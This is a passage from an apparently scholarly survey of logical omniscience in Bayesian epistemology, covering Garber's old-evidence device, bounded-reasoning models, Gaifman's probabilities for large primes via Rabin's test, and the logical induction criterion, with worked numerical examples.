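In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber approached the problem through a puzzle about scientific reasoning. In 1915, Albert Einstein argued for his equations of gravity by showing that they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian cannot make sense of this argument, because conditionalizing on evidence that is already certain leaves credences unchanged. Garber replied that Einstein gained confidence from discovering that his equations implied the oddity, which a logically omniscient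 Einstein would have known as soon as he wrote them down.

Garber also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as a worse failing than ignorance of fact. He wrote that not knowing the least prime number above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

Garber considered letting people have incoherent credences and repair them as they learn. On this model, someone who finds that A implies B sets her credence in B given A to 1 and then adjusts the rest to restore coherence. He objected that this gives her too little guidance, because some adjustments would raise her confidence in a theory and others would lower it. He preferred ordinary conditionalization, which requires her to have an intermediate credence in "A implies B" before she learns it.

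His device is to add such sentences to the agent's language and treat each one as a simple unit, like "it is raining". Coherence then puts no limit on the credence in "A implies B" taken by itself. One equation connects it with A and B:

$$cr(A \text{ and ``}A \text{ implies } B\text{''}) = cr(A \text{ and } B \text{ and ``}A \text{ implies } B\text{''}).$$

The equation gives a credence of 0 to the case in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. Once the agent has conditionalized on "A implies B", her credence in A therefore cannot exceed her credence in B.

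To apply this to Mercury, suppose that Einstein was certain of the oddity and had the following credences before he did the calculation:

| | Equations imply the oddity | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Equations true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Equations false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

His credence in the equations is 0.3. When he finds the implication, he drops the right-hand column, and his credence becomes 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. He could also have started with 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.4 in the bottom row. These credences satisfy the equation too, but the same discovery would then lower his credence in the equations from 0.3 to 0.25. Garber's device allows old evidence to support a new theory but doesn't explain why it should. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this kind cannot solve the problem, and that the classical theory already has a straightforward answer.

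Pettigrew adopts Garber's sentences but thinks they cannot represent all logical learning. The person who notices that C is the sentence "A or B" rules out four of her eight cases, but she does not become certain of any sentence she already had a credence in. Conditionalization does not tell her how to update her credences, since she had credences in A, B and C but none in the eight separate cases.

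Garber's agent is still omniscient about part of logic. Her language contains every sentence built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not", and coherence requires her to be certain of every such sentence that is true by virtue of those three words alone. The same three words are enough to define each digit of a binary product from the digits of the two numerals. The last digit of the product, for example, is 1 exactly when both last digits are 1, and the rules for carrying are longer combinations of the same kind. If the language has a simple sentence for each digit of the two numerals, Ann has to know her product at once. A given 400-digit number is prime exactly when a certain formula, with millions of connecting words, is true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not".

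Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, endorse Ellery Eells's 1985 objection that even a small language contains logical truths so complicated that it would be wrong to insist on a credence of 1 in them. They add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, whatever language they reason in, so restricting the language does not address the cause.

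### If anything not yet refuted is possible

Hacking and Pettigrew avoid Eells's objection because they do not require everyone to be certain of any particular logical truth, but their theories seem to permit almost anything. Suppose someone has never considered whether "it is sunny and windy" implies "it is sunny". Their rules allow her to give 0.9 to "it is sunny and windy" and 0.2 to "it is sunny". The less she reasons, the more cases she leaves open and the more freedom she has, and if she does no reasoning at all, she can have any credences.

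Hacking did not want to limit this freedom with rules about what a person must already know. If she had to know every conclusion that follows in one simple step from what she knows, then repeating the rule would require her to know everything that simple steps can prove. As Skipper and Bjerring quote him, such rules "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge." He described the classical sure-loss argument as a club for driving people into reasoning, and suggested that there might be a better one. Skipper and Bjerring take the better club to be a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the bettor, but such a bookmaker will also have overlooked any inconsistency that she has overlooked. They agree with Eells that on this view a person is rational as long as she has not noticed her mistakes, however obvious they are.

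Dogramaci made a similar complaint, that the weakened requirement of certainty is empty because any claim might be false as far as somebody can tell. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that there is no claim of which everybody must be certain, and that some people may still have to be certain of some claims. A logic teacher who has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p" has ruled out every case in which the implication fails. Ruling out cases is a different process from setting credences, so a lapse could still leave him with a credence of 0.5 in the implication, which would be irrational.

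This reply does not help with the person who never thought about the weather sentences. For her case, Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information. We can criticise her ignorance if she could expect the benefit of thinking to outweigh the time and effort it would take. Under this proposal, her credences break no rule, and her fault is that she stopped thinking too soon.

A more direct remedy would be to make only the obvious implications compulsory. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a short proof that this is impossible for a single set of credences. A person respects the implication from A to B if her credence in B is at least as high as her credence in A. Take a long proof in which every step from one line to the next is obvious. If she respects each step, her credences satisfy

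$$cr(A_1) \le cr(A_2) \le \dots \le cr(A_n),$$

and so she respects the implication from the first line to the last, which may be a theorem that took centuries to find. Skipper and Bjerring reach the same conclusion about the possibilities themselves. If every possibility that an agent leaves open contains all the obvious consequences of what is true in it, then it contains all the remote ones as well.

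### What a few steps of reasoning can reach

Skipper and Bjerring therefore place no logical requirements on what an agent believes at a given moment, and represent her competence by what she could come to believe. They choose a set of simple rules, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B", and let n be the number of times she can apply them. If B is one step from A and C is one step from B, C may be two steps from A, which is too many for an agent whose n is 1.

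They model her state of mind as a collection of weighted lists of sentences, each representing one way things might be. Some lists describe possible worlds, while others may be incomplete or contradictory in any way. Her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the lists in which it is true. When she reasons for n steps, she extends each incomplete or contradictory list with sentences she can derive from it in n steps or fewer. The weights stay the same.

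Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that the digits of some 400-digit number add up to a multiple of 3. All her lists also contain two facts she learned at school: if the digits add up to a multiple of 3, the number is divisible by 3, and if it is divisible by 3, it is not prime. She has never put these together, so none of her lists contains "the number is not prime", and her credence in that sentence is 0. With one step she can add "the number is divisible by 3" to the lists that carry 0.6 of the weight. With a second step she can add "the number is not prime" to the same lists, which raises her credence in it to 0.6.

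Skipper and Bjerring prove in general that if B is within n steps of A and the agent has credence x in A, then some reasoning of at most n steps would bring her credence in B to x or more. Likewise, if she could prove a logical truth from no premises in n steps, she could become certain of it. They have to redefine conditional credence, because a list may contain both A and B without containing "A and B". The credence in A given B becomes the weight of the lists containing both, divided by the weight of the lists containing B, and Bayes' theorem still holds.

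In this model, the person with credence 0.9 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.2 in "it is sunny" can correct herself in one step, but she isn't required to. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what agents can infer, whereas a theory of rationality should describe what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can do, the model at least limits what we may demand of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should demand particular inferences. A person who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities, just as a person who gathered all the evidence within reach would collect a lot of useless information. This is a sensible reply about idle conclusions, but correcting the weather credences could matter to someone about to bet on them.

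### Watson's note

Elga and Rayo want a theory that covers decisions as well. In their main example, Professor Moriarty has given Dr Watson a difficult logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking is obviously reasonable. But if Watson had the credences that the standard axioms require, he would already be certain of the answer. Looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing, so the rule of maximising expected utility would forbid it.

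Letting Watson have incoherent credences would solve this problem, but Elga and Rayo see a difficulty in using them to guide action. Suppose a pianist has to choose which finger of her left hand to use. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same choice. If her credences differ between the two descriptions, the same choice can have two expected values, and a theory needs a principled way to choose between them.

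Elga and Rayo propose instead that one person can have several sets of credences, each coherent and each in force in different circumstances. A crossword solver cannot fill in four blanks followed by the letters M and T, but if someone asked him whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in those letters, he would say yes at once. He has the information when answering that question but not when looking at the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent him by a table that pairs each kind of situation with a set of credences. In each situation, he should maximise expected utility using the credences paired with it.

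Each set of credences is spread over ordinary possible worlds, including some in which "and", "or" and "not" do not have their usual meanings. A coherent set can therefore leave a person unsure whether a complicated sentence is true by logic alone. But when someone who understands the three words attends to certain sentences, the credences they are using at that moment must treat the words correctly as they apply to those sentences. For example, a person who has "it is sunny" and "it is windy" in mind cannot give "it is sunny and windy" more credence than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo modelled this local form of coherence on work by Gaifman, who had criticised both Hacking and Garber.

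Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented, but he did not know that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. On Elga and Rayo's account, Frege could see each obvious implication when he attended to it, but before the letter he never had all the relevant ones available together. The chain of inequalities does not apply to him, because its links belong to different sets of credences.

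They show how thinking works in this model with a bet. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

$$\big((S \text{ and not-}W) \text{ or } S\big) \text{ and } \big(\text{not-}(W \text{ and } S) \text{ and } ((S \text{ and } W) \text{ or } W)\big).$$

At first, Watson sees only a long sentence that might well be true. If he gives it a credence of 0.3, the ticket looks worth £30 to him. He then attends to S and not-W, then to the whole opening clause, and sees that it is true exactly when S is. He likewise finds that the last clause is true exactly when W is. The middle clause rules out S and W both being true, so the sentence is a contradiction. At each stage he conditionalizes on what he has just noticed about the words, and ends with a credence of 0 and declines the ticket.

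Elga and Rayo answer the objection that the view is too permissive by treating attention as something Watson chooses. Besides buying the ticket or refusing it, he can look at another part of the sentence. If he thinks he will probably learn something from a part he has not yet examined, and he cares enough about the money, looking has the highest expected utility, and buying at once would be irrational by his own credences. Maximizing expected utility does not require him to think about logical truths irrelevant to anything he wants.

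Their constraint can still require too much, as Elga and Rayo learned from Dogramaci. A poker player attends to the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". She gives them credences of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The constraint requires her to give exactly 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart", but few people would call her irrational for not having done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model. They expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to ordinary people would be too messy for a neat mathematical definition.

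These models give little help to the bettor on the googolth digit of π, because she cannot reach the digit in a few steps or find it by attending to parts of the question. If she gives 0.91 to the value 4 and 0.01 to each of the others, her credences add up to 1, and further thought may not be worth the effort. She is then as rational, by Hacking's axioms, Pettigrew's norm and both of the later models, as someone who gives each value 0.1. If she did the same for a long run of digits in which every value appeared a tenth of the time, her total penalty for the ten claims would average about 1.63 per digit, against 0.9 for the even spread. But a critic who uses this against her has to explain why the frequencies among computed digits should govern her credence about one that nobody has computed.

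## Probability within a limited stock of proofs, with large primes as the example

A critic of the bettor's credences about π can appeal only to the digits that people have computed, but a critic of credences about primes can appeal to a theorem. By the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, about one in ln N of the numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Haim Gaifman used this theorem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), which gives a theory of credence for agents with limited resources and applies it to large primes.

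### Proofs that stay inside the stock

Gaifman begins with a finite set of sentences, which we can call the agent's stock. The agent has credences only in these sentences, and a proof counts only if every line of it is in the stock.

Suppose a stock contains "91 is prime", "91 is not prime", "91 is prime or not prime", and sentences stating that dividing 91 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder. 91 is 7 times 13, but the stock contains no sentence about that product. No proof within the stock settles whether 91 is prime, so the agent may have a credence between 0 and 1 that it is. If we add "7 × 13 = 91" and "if 7 × 13 = 91, then 91 is not prime", we can prove in one step that 91 is not prime.

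Gaifman's conditions (I) to (IV) are in substance the usual rules of probability, with proof inside the stock in place of proof in general:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A sentence with a proof inside the stock has credence 1.
3. If the stock contains a proof that A and B are not both true, and also contains "A or B", the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.
4. If the stock contains a proof that A and B are equivalent, they have the same credence.

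In ordinary probability theory, the last condition follows from the other three. If A and B are equivalent, then "A or not-B" is a theorem, and A and not-B exclude each other, so their credences add up to 1. The credences in B and not-B also add up to 1, so A and B have the same credence. But this argument uses the sentences "not-B" and "A or not-B", which may be missing from the stock, so the condition must be assumed separately.

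Sentences that the stock proves equivalent count as one item. The operations "and", "or" and "not" combine these items only where the stock contains the resulting sentence, so some combinations are undefined. This structure, called the local algebra, follows the usual laws wherever its operations are defined.

A limit on the length of proofs would still force the agent to respect some longer proofs. Suppose she must respect every proof of up to 100 lines, that A and B have a 60-line proof of equivalence, and that B and C have one of 70 lines. She must then give A the same credence as B, and B the same credence as C, so she must give A and C the same credence, although the combined proof has about 130 lines. Longer chains of proofs would extend this requirement without end. With a fixed stock of sentences, joining two permitted proofs always gives another permitted proof, because every line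 is still in the stock. A theorem lacks a permitted proof only if each of its proofs uses a sentence outside the stock.

Gaifman also departs from Hacking here. Suppose someone knows A and knows "if A then B", but has never put them together. Hacking's axioms let her give B a credence of 0.5, which breaks the standard axioms, because she has not done the reasoning. On Gaifman's account, if the stock contains all three sentences and proves the first two, it also proves B, so her credence in B must be 1. If B is not in the stock, she has no credence in it. Gaifman's agent therefore has fewer credences, but they are consistent with every proof in her stock.

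The objection to Garber is that his agent has to know all the truths of "and", "or" and "not", and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for recognising them all. A small stock of proofs leaves out the truths that take a lot of computation to recognise, along with everything else the agent has no room for.

### Ten tests on a number with 121 digits

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, described a fast test for large numbers, which other researchers soon simplified. To test an odd number n, the algorithm writes n − 1 as an odd number u times a power of 2. It picks a random whole number b from 1 to n − 1, raises it to the power u, and finds the remainder on division by n. If n is prime, either this remainder is 1 or n − 1, or repeatedly squaring it and taking the remainder again produces n − 1 within a number of steps set by the power of 2. Any other result proves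 that n is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

For 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so u is 45 and no squaring is needed. If b is 2, the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is composite. If b is 10, the remainder is 90, and 91 passes the test. Of the values of b from 1 to 90, 72 prove that 91 is composite and 18 do not.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, when used as b in the test, show that it is composite. A composite number therefore has at most one chance in four of passing each test with a fresh random b, while a prime always passes. Rabin and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt used the test to search downwards from 2<sup>400</sup>, and the first number they identified as prime was 2<sup>400</sup> − 593, which has 121 digits. Finding such a number took minutes at most on a medium-sized computer of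 the time.

Gaifman's analysis turns such results into a credence by Bayes' rule. The odds of primality are the credence that n is prime divided by the credence that it is composite. After n passes k tests,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass } k \text{ tests} \mid \text{prime})}{\Pr(\text{pass } k \text{ tests} \mid \text{composite})} \ge \text{old odds} \times 4^k.$$

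The top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is at most 1/4<sup>k</sup>, so ten passes multiply the odds by at least 4<sup>10</sup>, a little over a million.

The old odds come from the agent's credence before testing (her prior). Near 2<sup>400</sup>, about one number in 277 is prime, so assuming a prior of at least 1/1000 is cautious. With a prior of 1/1000, the old odds are 1 to 999, and ten passes raise them to at least about 1,050 to 1, which puts the credence in primality above about 1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>. Fifty passes multiply the odds by at least 2<sup>100</sup>. Since the old odds are roughly 2<sup>−10</sup>, the credence rises above about 1 − 2<sup>−90</sup>.

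The agent has reached this credence without finding a proof that the number is prime. Her stock must contain Rabin's theorem and the results of her calculations, but it need not contain a list of possible factors.

### Why 4<sup>−k</sup> is not the chance that the number is composite

The chance that a composite number passes k tests is at most 4<sup>−k</sup>. People often report this as a limit on the chance that a number is composite once it has passed k tests, but that chance also depends on how many composites the tester tries for each prime.

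Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, call the 4<sup>−k</sup> reading a popular belief and show that the usual reasoning for it is fallacious. Suppose a collection being searched contains one prime for every trillion composites, and each composite has exactly a one-in-four chance of passing each test. After ten tests, nearly a million composites would remain for every prime, so a number that passed all ten would almost certainly be composite.

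Their main example is a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that if someone certified a billion primes with 25 tests each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one in a million. His figure is a billion times 4<sup>−25</sup>. But a random search among odd numbers near 2<sup>400</sup> tests about 138 composites for each prime it finds. If each composite had exactly one chance in four of passing each test, the expected number of mistakes would be more than a hundred times Knuth's figure.

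Knuth's claim is still true, because the test catches most composites much more often than Rabin's theorem guarantees. Only about 2% of the choices of b below 42,799 let that number pass, and none let 15,015 pass except 1 and 15,014, which the test never uses. Beauchemin and colleagues also proved that a composite that often passes is easy to factor. For example, testing 91 with b = 3 gives a remainder of 27, and 27 + 1 shares the factor 7 with 91. For any odd composite that is not a power of a single prime, at least as many choices of b reveal a factor in this way as let the number pass.

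*Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* (Burthe 1996) completed a proof that, when the tester picks odd numbers of a given length at random, 4<sup>−k</sup> is a correct upper limit on the chance that a number is composite after passing k times. For large numbers, the true chance can be far smaller. *The probability that a random probable prime is composite* (Kim and Pomerance 1989) studied an older test, which checks only whether b<sup>n−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, and showed that a random odd number up to 10<sup>100</sup> that passes it once has less than three chances in a hundred million of being composite. For random numbers of 120 digits, the table in PrimePages' *Probable-primes* gives a limit of about five in a trillion. One pass by a random number this large is thus stronger evidence than ten passes are in Gaifman's calculation, which assumes that every composite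 is as likely to pass as the worst-case composite.

That assumption is useful when somebody else supplies the number. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) constructed composites to pass the primality tests in widely used software. The encryption library OpenSSL, in its default configuration, declared some of these composites prime with probability 1/16, although its advertised error rate was 2<sup>−80</sup>. Others always passed the test in GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, when the test was run for the recommended minimum number of rounds. Results about random numbers do not apply to numbers that an attacker has chosen, but Gaifman's calculation does, provided that the tester picks each b at random and, before testing, assigns the number a probability of at least 1/1000 of being prime.

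*A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (Massimo and Paterson, 2020) presents a test that has at most one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of giving a wrong answer, whatever number the user enters. This guarantee holds without a prior. A credence about whether the number is prime still requires one, but the prior matters much less when the test is this strong. Even someone who started with one chance in a billion that the number was prime would, after it passed the test, have a credence of only about 2<sup>−98</sup> that it was composite.

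### The two sets of stones

Rabin rejected the idea that a single number has a probability of being prime, calling it "nonsensical since n is either prime or not." He took the error probability to describe the procedure, so that someone who ran the fifty-round test 2<sup>100</sup> times should expect at most about one wrong answer. Gaifman argues for treating uncertainty about arithmetic like uncertainty about physical facts, and he compares two sets of stones, one tested by chemistry and the other by arithmetic.

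Suppose each set has a million stones, of which a thousand are valuable. In one set, the valuable stones contain a metal that always turns a chemical blue. The chemical also turns blue on a worthless stone in up to a quarter of trials, independently each time. In the other set, each stone carries a large number, and the valuable stones are those whose number is prime. A dealer tests every stone ten times and keeps those that pass every time. From either set, he keeps all thousand valuable stones and, on average, at most one worthless stone.

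A customer who buys one of the remaining stones at random will get a valuable one about 999 times in 1,000, whichever set it comes from. Rabin's objection applies equally to the chemical stones, since each either contains the metal or does not. If the customer would pay $99 for a chemical stone worth $100, it is hard to see why she should not pay the same for a numbered one.

A defender of logical omniscience can reply that the customer can read a number that already determines whether the stone is valuable, whereas nothing she can see on a chemical stone determines what it contains. But the number helps her only if she can get from it to a factor or to a proof of primality. If her stock of proofs gives her no way to do that, the digits are no more use to her than the colour of the chemical stone. The arithmetical test may even be more reliable than the chemical one, because an unnoticed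 impurity could make a real chemical test give the same wrong result ten times in a row, whereas Rabin's limit holds for every fresh random b.

The comparison is less helpful for a number that nobody drew from a set. Rabin and Pratt found 2<sup>400</sup> − 593 by counting down, so an agent who wants a prior for it must decide which numbers to compare it with. The table shows several reasonable choices, using the density of primes near 2<sup>400</sup> and Rabin's limit of one in four.

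| Numbers used for comparison | Share that are prime | Chance of being composite after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaifman's cautious minimum | 1 in 1,000 | at most 1 in 1,050 |
| All numbers of about this size | 1 in 277 | at most 1 in 3,800 |
| Odd numbers | 1 in 139 | at most 1 in 7,600 |
| Numbers that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide | 1 in 74 | at most 1 in 14,400 |
| Numbers that no prime below 1,000 divides | about 1 in 22 | at most 1 in 49,000 |

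An agent who has done the divisions should use the narrowest group they justify, since a wider one would ignore something she has worked out. Gaifman's minimum is safe for all of these groups. But moving from "one in 139 of these numbers is prime" to a credence of 1/139 that this one is prime requires an extra principle, which conditions (I) to (IV) do not supply. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, later modelled fair bets on unproved statements and concluded that some subjectivity would remain. He applied this to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's proposal that mathematicians might publish "semi-rigorous" results with a stated probability of being true. If MacFie is right, two careful mathematicians could attach different probabilities to the same result.

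### A coin with a hidden mechanism

Gaifman uses another example to show a limit on how good a bounded agent's prior can be. Suppose a coin seems to land at random, but each result is determined by a hidden pseudorandom mechanism, which computes a long sequence that looks like fair tosses from a short string of digits (the seed). Someone whose prior treats the tosses as fair and independent will give heads a credence of 0.5 on every toss, however many results she has seen, because she began with a credence of 0 in the mechanism and conditionalization never raises a credence of 0.

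A more open-minded observer might give a credence of 0.01 to the hypothesis that a known type of mechanism is at work, with a seed of 40 binary digits. If one of the 2<sup>40</sup> seeds reproduces the first 100 results exactly, and no other seed does, the odds in favour of the mechanism become

$$\frac{0.01 \times 2^{-40}}{0.99 \times 2^{-100}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{16}.$$

She can then predict the remaining tosses almost with certainty. But finding the right seed by trying them all may take about a trillion trials, or nearly two weeks at a million trials a second. With a seed of 128 binary digits, she would, like Shannon's codebreaker, have enough evidence but not enough time to use it. The observer who assumed a fair coin can state her credence without any of this work.

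Gaifman had proved a result of this kind with Marc Snir in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). They called a prior dogmatic about a consistent hypothesis if it gives that hypothesis a credence of 0. They showed that a prior must become more complex to give positive credence to wider classes of consistent hypotheses. They measured complexity by how hard the prior is to define in the language of arithmetic, and only suggested that the same pattern might appear on a finer scale. Their theory also gave every purely arithmetical sentence a credence of 0 or 1, an assumption that Gaifman's later theory drops.

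The trade-off also applies to computing time. For any program that gives a credence for the next toss based on the results so far, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the result to which the program gives the lower credence, or heads if the two are equal. The program's credence in the first n results is then at most 2<sup>−n</sup>, which is below one in a million for the first 20. Yet a slightly longer program can generate the whole sequence by running the original one and choosing the opposite of what it favors, or heads in a tie. A forecaster with more computing time could include this sequence among her hypotheses, but the same method would then produce another sequence that her program predicts badly.

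So no computable prior allows for every pattern that a computer could produce. A bounded agent has to choose which patterns to consider, and each one she adds may take time she needs for something else.

### Who chooses the sentences

Gaifman's four conditions require an agent to respect every proof in her stock, but they do not specify which sentences she should put in it. An agent who leaves out "7 × 13 = 91" may give "91 is prime" a credence of 0.99, even if she could have done the multiplication in a few seconds. Critics found a similar freedom in Hacking's theory, but here the agent gains it by leaving sentences out of her stock.

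A small stock makes the credences practical to compute. If each step of a proof uses at most two earlier lines, an agent with a thousand sentences needs at most about a billion checks to find everything they prove. The four conditions then become linear equations and inequalities, which efficient algorithms can solve. Gaifman's theory passes the first of the four tests as long as the stock is small enough for the time available.

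However, credences that satisfy the conditions in a small stock can still lead to an easily avoidable loss. Suppose the bettor on π gives a credence of 0.5 to each of "the digit is 1", "the digit is 2" and "the digit is 3". Her stock also contains the three pairs, such as "the digit is 1 or 2", and she gives each pair a credence of 1. Every sum she can check is correct. But she will pay $150 for three tickets, one on each digit, that each pay $100 if they win. At most one can win, so she will lose at least $50. If she adds "the digit is 1, 2 or 3" to her stock, with the proof that 3 excludes the other two, the third condition requires a credence of 1.5 in the new sentence. Credences can't exceed 1, so she has to change some of hers, and the conditions don't determine which ones.

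Even a well-chosen stock would not determine her credence in each value of the remote digit, since Gaifman's conditions, like Hacking's, permit any ten credences that add up to 1. The theory does much better on the second and third tests for large primes, because the agent can base a prior on the density of primes, and Rabin's theorem limits how often a composite passes his primality test. The prior depends on the choice of comparison group, and the theory gives only a minimum credence, such as 0.999. That minimum is enough for the agent to accept a bet at favourable odds, but to name an exact price she must also estimate how often composites of this kind pass.

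As for the fourth test, a single failed round proves that the number is composite and brings the credence in primality to 0. No number of passes brings it to 1, though a proof of primality does so once all its lines are in the stock. For smaller numbers, however, passes can amount to a proof. Beauchemin and colleagues report that no composite below 25 billion passes the test with all four of the bases 2, 5, 7 and 13. An agent with this fact in her stock can be certain that an odd number in that range is prime once it passes with all four bases, while an agent without it gets only strong evidence from the same calculations.

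## Credences as prices that no efficient trader can beat

Neither Hacking's axioms nor Gaifman's conditions require the bettor on π to use the frequencies of the digits computed so far. Since about 2015, several researchers have tried to develop a standard that requires credences to reflect any pattern, proved or not. On their approach, credences that ignore a pattern are faulty if a program with limited computing time could keep making money by betting against them.

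### The Benford test

Earlier proposals had a program revise its credence in each sentence forever, and treated the limit of the revisions as its answer. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) took a different approach because such limits are of little use for unfinished calculations. A coherent limit must give a credence of 1 to the output of every terminating program, and so to the true value of the googolth digit of π. The hard part of the earlier work was therefore assigning credences to sentences that no proof can settle, and it left open what to believe about the digit before it has been calculated.

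Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a credence within a time limit, and they suggested a minimum standard, a test based on the first digits of certain powers of 3. Among all powers of 3, the share whose first digit is 1 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 0.30103. This is a case of Benford's law, by which low first digits are more common than high ones. The powers in the test grow extremely fast. The first is 27, the second is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number.

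A program passes the Benford test if its credence in "the nth of these numbers begins with 1" approaches 0.30103 as n increases. It may run for a long time, but not long enough to compute the numbers. The claim that 0.30103 is the best credence is a conjecture, since the first digits might follow some pattern that nobody has found.

A program that printed 0.30103 every time would also pass, so the test has a general form, which covers every sequence of claims that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Suppose each claim in a sequence is provable or refutable, and a fast program k binary digits long selects some of the claims. Let r be the share of true claims among the first m that it selects. The sequence looks like tosses of a coin with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every such program and every m from 3 upwards,

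$$|r - p| < c\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\log m}{m}}.$$

Real coin tosses would almost certainly satisfy this condition. A sequence fails it if some fast rule can keep picking out claims that are true more often than the rest.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also addresses the choice of comparison group, which Gaifman's conditions left to the agent. For each group that contains the claim and can be defined by a short program, it calculates how often the members it has had time to settle are true. It also considers short programs that pick out part of a group, because the group's overall frequency is a poor guide to a claim from an unusual part. It then outputs the credence that holds up best against the most damaging of these programs. The algorithm penalizes longer programs, so contrived groups have little effect on the result.

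This algorithm passes the general test, but the test does not require the credences in related sentences to fit together. The paper left open whether one program could both pass the test and have credences that converge to coherent ones.

### Prices, proofs and traders

A year later, in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) derived versions of both properties from a single condition about betting. They imagine an agent who posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell shares at the posted prices. A price of 0.75 represents a credence of 0.75.

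Meanwhile, a separate process proves more and more theorems. By day n it might have found every theorem of standard arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, and makes every theorem found so far true. It may still assign "true" to a false sentence about π that the process has not yet refuted. Plausible worlds play the same role as Hacking's personally possible cases, except that a mechanical process determines when to exclude one.

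Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that its computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders may depend on all the prices so far. Its net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a series of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

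Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, and its proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, and this is the most it can lose. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. Its gain keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the trader exploits this market.

A trader can profit even if no sentence it bought is ever proved. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but can never prove or refute either one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has paid $5, and its shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this market with one that pays only when a sentence is proved. Prices in that second market would measure whether a sentence is provable, and a sentence known to be unprovable would be worth nothing even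 if it might be true.

Under the ordinary sure-loss argument, the bettor on π is at fault because somebody who knew the digit could take her money. The new criterion counts only losses to efficient programs, so she is not at fault for not knowing a digit that no efficient program could find. But it is stricter than a contest with a bookmaker who knows exactly what she knows, because some traders will use patterns she has overlooked. She must eventually set prices that those traders cannot exploit either.

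### Selling sevens too cheaply

Suppose a market prices "this digit is 7" at $0.05 for each digit of π in turn, and a share pays $1 if the digit is 7. A trader that bought one share for each of the first million decimal places would pay $50,000 and receive $99,800, a gain of almost 5 cents a share. The table shows what a trader would gain or lose on those digits at three different prices.

| Price of each share | Buying one share per digit | Selling one share per digit |
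|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | gains $49,800 | loses $49,800 |
| 0.10 | loses $200 | gains $200 |
| 0.15 | loses $50,200 | gains $50,200 |

The buyer does not need to predict any particular digit. It has to know only that the price is too low on average.

For remote digits, the trader also has to control its risk. Suppose the market prices a new digit each day, and the process settles the digit from day n only on day 2<sup>n</sup>. By day 1,000, it has settled nine digits. A trader that has bought a share every day at 5 cents then holds 991 unsettled shares, which cost $49.55 in total, and all of them are worthless in some plausible world. This possible loss keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the market, however well it does on the settled digits.

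A more patient trader buys one share and waits until the process settles it before buying another, so it never has more than 5 cents in unsettled shares. If a tenth of the digits it buys are sevens in the long run, its average gain approaches 5 cents a share. It may lose money at first, but its total eventually stays above zero, so its losses are bounded and its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 5 cents.

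The same reasoning applies to any fixed distance from 0.1. If the price fell below 0.09 infinitely often, a patient trader could buy each time and gain at least a cent a share on average, with no limit on the total profit, and could profit in the same way by selling if the price rose above 0.11 infinitely often. The market's prices for successive digits must therefore approach 0.1.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

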